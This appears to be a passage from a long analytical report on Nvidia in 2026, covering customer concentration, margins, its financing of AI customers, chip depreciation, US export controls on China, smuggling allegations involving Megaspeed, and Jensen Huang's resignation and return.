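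AI may also make competing chips easier to design. The GPU design that AMD sent for manufacturing in November 2026 included changes that OpenAI's models had identified. OpenAI reported gains of up to 14 percent in power, performance and area over designs that engineers had already optimized. As with kernels, this probably helps smaller rivals more than it helps Nvidia.

### How concentrated the customers are

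Hyperscalers accounted for 56 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October quarter. Nvidia emphasizes the rest of the business, and its CFO, Kress, has said that about half comes from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*).

Nvidia reported the exact figure for the quarter to July as 45 percent in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Since hyperscalers rent some of that capacity, final demand is more concentrated than the split implies. The split also depends on how Nvidia classifies its customers. During that quarter it reclassified one company as a hyperscaler because that company's business model had changed, and restated earlier periods to match.

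Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies rent much of it to others, so they don't necessarily decide which chips to use. Epoch AI also thinks that the top AI labs don't use most of the world's AI computing power, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. If that continues, the customers best able to leave CUDA will make up a growing share of the market.

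### Share of revenue and share of computing power

In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $62.3 billion. In roughly the same months, AMD reported $5.4 billion of data-center revenue, including CPUs, and Broadcom, which helps Google and others turn their designs into finished chips, reported $8.4 billion of AI revenue. Nvidia's share of the three companies' total was about 82 percent. This is a rough estimate of its share of AI chip revenue, because it leaves out smaller and Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia's and Broadcom's figures include networking equipment.

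Epoch AI counts computing power instead. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, and converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. In January 2026 it put Nvidia's share of the total at a little over 60 percent. It divides the chips among owners using analysts' estimates, company disclosures, capital spending and its own study of large data centers. Google owned more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs.

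One of the two percentages covers a single quarter's sales, and the other covers chips accumulated over several years. Epoch's early data also make Nvidia's past share look too high, because they leave out TPUs from before 2023. But much of the gap could come from Nvidia's prices.

A chip that costs 1 to make sells for 4 at a gross margin of 75 percent, and for 2 at a margin of 50 percent. Suppose Nvidia earns the higher margin, its rivals earn the lower one, and all of them deliver the same computing power per unit of manufacturing cost. If buyers spend 80 on Nvidia's chips and 20 on the others, they get 80/4 = 20 units of computing power from Nvidia and 20/2 = 10 from its rivals. An 80/20 split of revenue is therefore a 67/33 split of computing power. In general, if *s* is Nvidia's share of revenue, *m* its margin and *k* its rivals' margin, its share of computing power is

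*s*(1 − *m*) / [*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *k*)].

The result depends on the assumptions. If *k* is 65 percent, Huang's figure for the firms that help design custom chips, Nvidia's share of computing power rises to 74 percent. That share would also be higher if Nvidia got more computing power per dollar of manufacturing cost. Peak speed leaves out the links and software that let a rack use its chips fully, which is where Nvidia says its advantage lies.

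Nvidia could lose much of its profit without losing a customer. If competition pushed its gross margin from 75 to 50 percent while unit costs and the number of chips sold stayed the same, its revenue would fall by half and its gross profit by two-thirds. A large buyer with a working alternative can push for lower prices even if it never switches.

### Why margins are falling

Kress blames memory prices for the expected drop in Nvidia's gross margin, from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent. She told investors in August that memory prices would rise further the following year. She expected the margin to settle at 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028, after price increases took effect.

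This points to costs rather than competition. Shilov also linked Nvidia's new pricing for fiscal 2028 to rising costs, and a company losing customers to cheaper chips would find it hard to raise prices. Nvidia cited higher demand and more support from suppliers when it raised its growth forecast in November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

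The size of the fall is also consistent with her explanation. Take the chip that costs 1 and sells for 4. If the cost rises to 1.2 and Nvidia raises the price by the same 0.2, it still earns 3 per chip, but its margin falls from 75 to about 71 percent. Expensive memory may even help Nvidia against its rivals, which also need high-bandwidth memory. Adding 0.2 raises a price of 4 by 5 percent, but it raises a rival's price of 2 by 10 percent.

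Skeptics can still ask why Nvidia doesn't charge more during a shortage. To keep a 75 percent margin in this example, it would have to raise the price to 4.8. Nvidia may be holding back to preserve long relationships with customers, or because it knows the largest of them would speed up their own chip programs, and Kress's explanation doesn't rule out either reason.

### Customers that Nvidia helps to finance

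Many AI labs and smaller clouds can't borrow enough to build all the computing power they want. Lenders prefer a tenant with a strong credit rating and a long contract, and these companies usually have neither. Nvidia does have a strong rating of Aa1 from Moody's, one step below the top, although EconoTimes reported in November that Moody's had lowered the company's outlook from positive to stable.

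The simplest way Nvidia helps a lab is by buying shares in it. The lab spends money on computing power, much of which comes from Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records the chip sales as revenue, and it also records changes in the value of its shareholdings. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it reported $23.7 billion of pre-tax gains on equity securities and net income of $118 billion.

Nvidia can also secure sales indirectly by guaranteeing a customer's lease payments. At the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, is developing the land, power and buildings, which OpenAI is to lease for 20 years. Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion in lease payments if OpenAI fails to make them, which makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow. In return, the site will use only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment installed there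 to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue.

The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centers become ready for service, with the first expected in fiscal 2029. It shrinks as OpenAI pays. Kress clarified that financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment must all be under way before the guarantee applies, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

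Nvidia promises smaller cloud companies that it will pay for part of a data center's capacity if nobody else rents it. Suppose a cloud company hopes to earn $1 billion a year and Nvidia guarantees $400 million of that. A lender can count on the $400 million, so the company can borrow the money to buy Nvidia's GPUs. If other customers fill the data center, Nvidia pays nothing and takes a share of the revenue above the guaranteed amount. If they don't, Nvidia has to pay for computing power it may not need. Nvidia has also signed some data-center leases itself and expects to pass them on to other companies.

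| Form of support | Amount ($ billion) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Investments already made in leading AI labs | Nearly 50 | August 2026 |
| Further commitments to buy shares in AI developers and other private companies | 25 | July 2026 |
| Commitments to pay for AI clouds' capacity | 36 | July 2026 |
| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | 20 | July 2026 |
| Guarantees for customers' data centers | 118 | November 2026 |

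Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of AI financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The maximum was $108.5 billion in August. Nvidia will lose money on a guarantee only if a customer defaults. Nvidia has also given some large customers with good credit ratings longer to pay. The average time it waits for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July.

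In October 2025 the short seller Jim Chanos asked why, if demand for computing power was supposed to be infinite, the sellers kept subsidizing the buyers. In *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026), Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, said that Nvidia's support makes it harder to tell how much demand for its chips would exist without that support.

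Kress anticipated the charge of "circular financing" on the August call. She said that the labs have plenty of customers but lack the credit history to borrow on the scale they need, and that Nvidia could move the equipment to another user if a lab failed. She expected labs that need Nvidia's financial backing to contribute roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, with the rest coming from customers that have strong credit ratings or are backed by a company that has one.

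Her estimate is a good answer to the claim that financing explains most of Nvidia's growth. Without those labs, Nvidia's forecasts still imply about $555 billion of revenue in fiscal 2028, more than it expects from all its customers in fiscal 2027. But this is a forecast, and some of the remaining sales would go to smaller clouds whose capacity Nvidia has promised to pay for.

The argument that the equipment could be moved elsewhere is weaker. It works if one lab fails while others are short of computing power. But if demand for AI fell generally, OpenAI might stop paying just when nobody else wanted the site. Nvidia would then owe money on its guarantees while its sales were falling and its supply commitments were coming due.

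Estrada, citing press reports, writes that Kress herself raised concerns inside Nvidia in the spring of 2026 about its backing of loans to AI startups that buy its chips. She reportedly questioned how Nvidia chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. In November she told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is also reportedly investigating the company. IANS's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the inquiry covers whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. Reuters reported that it covers accounting. The full scope is unknown, and the SEC does not comment on whether investigations exist. No public evidence ties the inquiry to the guarantees, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing.

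On 4 December Nvidia announced that it could not file its quarterly report on time, the first such delay since 2006. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) quotes the company's notice, which cites a board investigation of Huang and a former executive. Nvidia disclosed a material weakness in its controls, a flaw that could let a significant error in its accounts go unnoticed. It attributed the weakness to senior managers who had set a poor example and failed to report relationships as company policy requires. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the auditor PwC's earlier approval of the controls no longer holds. None of this shows that Nvidia's figures are wrong, but it gives investors less assurance about guarantees that were already hard to value.

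### How long the chips keep their value

The loans and the customers' profits both depend on how long a GPU keeps earning money. Companies spread the price of equipment over its expected life as an expense called depreciation. $40 billion of Nvidia's equipment costs its owner $6.7 billion a year if it lasts six years and $13.3 billion a year if it lasts three.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that AI chips are useful for only two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies, by assuming longer lives, would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. If he is right, AI is less profitable for them than it looks, and they will have less money and less reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips. The companies themselves disagree about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon cut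 the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half.

Kress answered that month that A100 chips from 2020 were still running at full capacity. In August 2026, she and Huang argued that Nvidia's equipment lasts because owners can give it new work as their needs change. That flexibility is an advantage over custom chips, which a lender could hardly rent to anyone else.

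But a busy chip can lose most of its value if its owner has to keep cutting the rental price. Huang joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". The shortage of computing power has so far kept old chips in demand, so Burry's argument has not really been tested. And if data centers earn back their cost within a year, as Huang says he has heard, whether a chip's useful life is three years or six matters much less.

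### What would separate the two views

Nvidia's share of newly installed computing power would be more informative than its share of revenue or of all existing chips. Its share of existing chips changes slowly. If Nvidia had 60 percent of them and supplied only half of the new chips while the total doubled, its share would still be 55 percent. Epoch's ownership estimates run to the end of 2025, before most of the capacity that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have ordered from Nvidia's rivals was due. Deliveries in 2027 should show whether those orders replace Nvidia's chips or add to them.

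Margins will be easiest to interpret once Vera Rubin is no longer new. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 72.4 percent in the quarter ending July 2025 to 75 percent a year later, which Nvidia attributed to a better mix of products from Blackwell Ultra. If Vera Rubin's margin recovers in the same way when memory gets cheaper, the current fall was due to costs, but if it stays near 72 percent, large customers have probably negotiated lower prices.

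Sales to buyers that Nvidia does not finance are harder to observe, because the company doesn't report them separately. To show them, it would have to disclose revenue from the labs it has invested in, the tenants whose leases it guarantees and the clouds whose capacity it has promised to buy. Kress has promised to be more selective. If Nvidia takes on fewer new guarantees and orders keep growing, that would be some evidence that demand never depended much on its help.

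## The dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China

China was once one of Nvidia's largest markets. Including Hong Kong, it accounted for 26 percent of revenue in fiscal 2022, the last full year before the United States restricted exports of AI chips, and 13 percent in fiscal 2025. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales of data-center chips to China came to $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of revenue. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no such sales (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Both governments contributed to the decline. The United States has repeatedly changed its rules, and China has kept out many of the chips the United States allowed.

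### How Nvidia fitted its chips to the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued the first broad limits on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a license if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions, with 600-gigabyte links and a score of about 5,000.

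Nvidia could keep selling chips in China if they fell short of just one of the conditions for restriction. It slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions there as the A800 and, later, the H800. For most AI arithmetic, these were as fast as the A100 and H100. Slower links make it harder to use thousands of chips together, but good engineers can partly compensate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that sent data between chips while they were still computing.

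A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test of link speed and kept the threshold of 4,800. The H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The score is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many of those operations a second. The H800 had the same score as the H100, so Nvidia could no longer sell it in China without a license.

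Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 2,370. Nvidia probably went that far below 4,800 because the rule also restricted chips that scored 2,400 or more if their performance per square millimeter was high enough. The table compares the main chips.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed, both directions (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
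|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. The H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model's weights in 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the H100, which raises the limit for a single user from 48 tokens a second to 57. Training depends much more on arithmetic, so the H20 could be almost seven times slower at it. The H20 is also slower than the H100 when serving many users at once. Still, it was useful for running models, which was becoming a larger part of AI work.

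### Washington says yes, Beijing says no

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock that it could not easily sell elsewhere. The administration reversed its decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and Trump then said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. But few orders followed, as Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

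In December 2025, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has almost seven times the H20's processing score.

BIS turned the offer into a rule in January (Federal Register, 2026). Until then, its default was to refuse licenses for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case if a chip scores less than 21,000 and has less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. This time the government set the limits to fit existing chips. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, while Blackwell exceeds both limits.

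The seller also has to certify that exports won't delay orders from American customers, and shipments to China can't exceed half of the product's US shipments. An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States before export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips enter the United States as imports on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share through a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive.

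Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The first deliveries reportedly came in August 2026. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

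These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, which fits the reported deliveries, but 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded those chips as sales, other companies may have brought them to Hong Kong, or the reported number may be too high.

On 17 November Kress, who was then also interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, said national security concerns were changing Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His comment suggests that pressure in Washington played a part, but Beijing's restrictions would have been reason enough to stop.

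### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use a GPU without importing it, for example by renting time on one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a license if they know advanced chips will go to a data center abroad that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

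"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, at one data center or at several that operate as a unit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s or 330 B200s would reach it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined score of about 32 million, so the threshold is a little over a third of that. The threshold is low enough to affect serious AI developers, although a company might still be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centers.

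The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Goods already on their way have a conditional 30-day grace period. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

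In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule. Members of Congress had accused the Commerce Department of lax enforcement.

The effects went beyond Chinese tenants. *No Red Flags*, a 2026 SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-center owners who had leased capacity to Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for similar projects.

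Nvidia announced on 30 November that it will require smaller cloud companies to use a tool that verifies who and where their users are, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). But Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Do the sales help or hurt the United States?

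Huang argues that the United States is better off if the rest of the world builds AI on American technology. In his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that America should always get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. He has argued for years that China has many of the world's AI researchers, that selling to them keeps them on CUDA, and that the income pays for research in the United States. He says that if Nvidia leaves China, Huawei will get the market and the money to improve its chips.

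Opponents reply that China has enough engineers and electricity but too few advanced chips, so selling it those chips relieves its main shortage. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and warned that China's military could use American AI technology. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, called for completely stopping advanced chips from reaching China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

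The argument about research money is weak at present. At a gross margin of 75 percent, $2.4 billion of sales yields $1.8 billion of gross profit, compared with Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion that quarter. In 2025 Huang estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, about 12 percent of the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2027. But supply limits Nvidia's growth, so many of those sales would replace sales to other customers. China would matter more to Nvidia's finances if demand elsewhere fell.

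Huang has better evidence that Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But a month later, DeepSeek released a model that ran on Huawei's chips from the day it was released. As Huang predicted, developers who can't count on getting Nvidia's chips have a strong reason to make their models work on Huawei's.

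Washington can't necessarily keep Chinese developers on CUDA by approving sales. Beijing restricts Nvidia's chips because it doesn't want to depend on them, and its restrictions give Huawei a protected market whatever Washington does. AI agents that can rewrite kernels for other chips would also make any remaining dependence on CUDA easier to end.

There is good evidence that computing power is scarce in China:

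- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.
- Tencent said in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment than planned because of the limited supply of AI chips.
- In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research.

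These companies would all benefit from looser controls, but investors had no reason to welcome Tencent's admission.

Huawei can't yet make enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's in China. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. SMIC, which manufactures the chips for Huawei, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and high-bandwidth memory is also scarce in China.

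A 910C scores about 12,500, so Huawei's planned output of 600,000 for the year would match the peak computing power of about 475,000 H200s. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, releasing them would add more computing power than that. The comparison uses Huawei's planned rather than actual production, and it leaves out the company's other chips and those of smaller Chinese companies. Even so, it supports the opponents' claim that large sales of the H200 would substantially ease China's shortage. Beijing's refusal shows that it is willing to accept some of that shortage to build up its own industry.

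### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Export controls can keep computing power scarce in China only if they stop chips from getting there. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of them to China. Such cases show that smuggling happens, but they don't establish its total scale.

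SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At the 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt that Nvidia plans for one of its sites, that would be roughly half a million chips. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan, because Taiwan records where it first ships a server and China records where the server was made. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping to China.

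The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a typical price for AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. An average price can't show which chips are inside a server or whether someone had a license for them. The trade figures are strong evidence of large-scale diversion, but the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private sources that outsiders can't check.

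Huang used to say there was no evidence of diversion. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he has now told senators he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Two days earlier, in nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning in the House, he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*.

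Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed denied breaking the law, and Nvidia said at the time that it had found no sign of diversion.

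Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends partly on whether it moved chips to China or rented them to Chinese customers from data centers elsewhere. Moving restricted chips to China without a license was illegal. Many companies treated renting as legal before the November rule, although BIS now suggests that some earlier arrangements broke the law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position contestable.

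In his statement to the Senate, Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. That leaves open whether Nvidia should have known. He said recent press reports had raised further questions and that Nvidia was still investigating. Lawmakers have said testimony from Nvidia's general counsel differed from Huang's, but their investigations are still open.

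Singapore had already attracted attention because of Nvidia's accounts. In fiscal 2025, customers with billing addresses there accounted for 18 percent of revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 percent. Nvidia said that large companies handle their invoices through Singapore. In August 2025 it said that more than 99 percent of the data-center computing revenue it billed there came from US-based customers. It later began reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters.

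The new method shows more accurately who buys the chips, but not where they end up. It also removes a large figure that had raised suspicion. Nvidia's explanation does not rule out diversion, since 1 percent of a very large amount can still be many chips. The change also makes it harder to compare China's share of revenue over time.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November 2026, after press reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The relationship allegedly created a conflict of interest in Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a customer under investigation. Press reports also alleged that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Huang says he never gave the executive confidential information and did not believe she worked for Chinese intelligence.

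Nvidia made Kress interim chief executive and appointed Jones as the first chair in the board's history. Jones soon said that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Days later, on 23 November, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Nvidia said that the board was satisfied with Huang's candor and, after hearing from senior US officials, was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Those officials belonged to an administration that wanted Huang back. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. None of this shows that the board was wrong, but it reinstated Huang before its own investigation, which a committee of independent directors oversees, had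 finished.

The board has also set up a National Security and Export Control Committee, made up entirely of independent directors, to oversee compliance with trade rules. Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee rather than to Huang. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang.

The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported on 28 November that investigations and export controls were still weighing on Nvidia's business in China and Southeast Asia after Huang's return. Senators have raised the possibility of subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. The Banking Committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the export licenses, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
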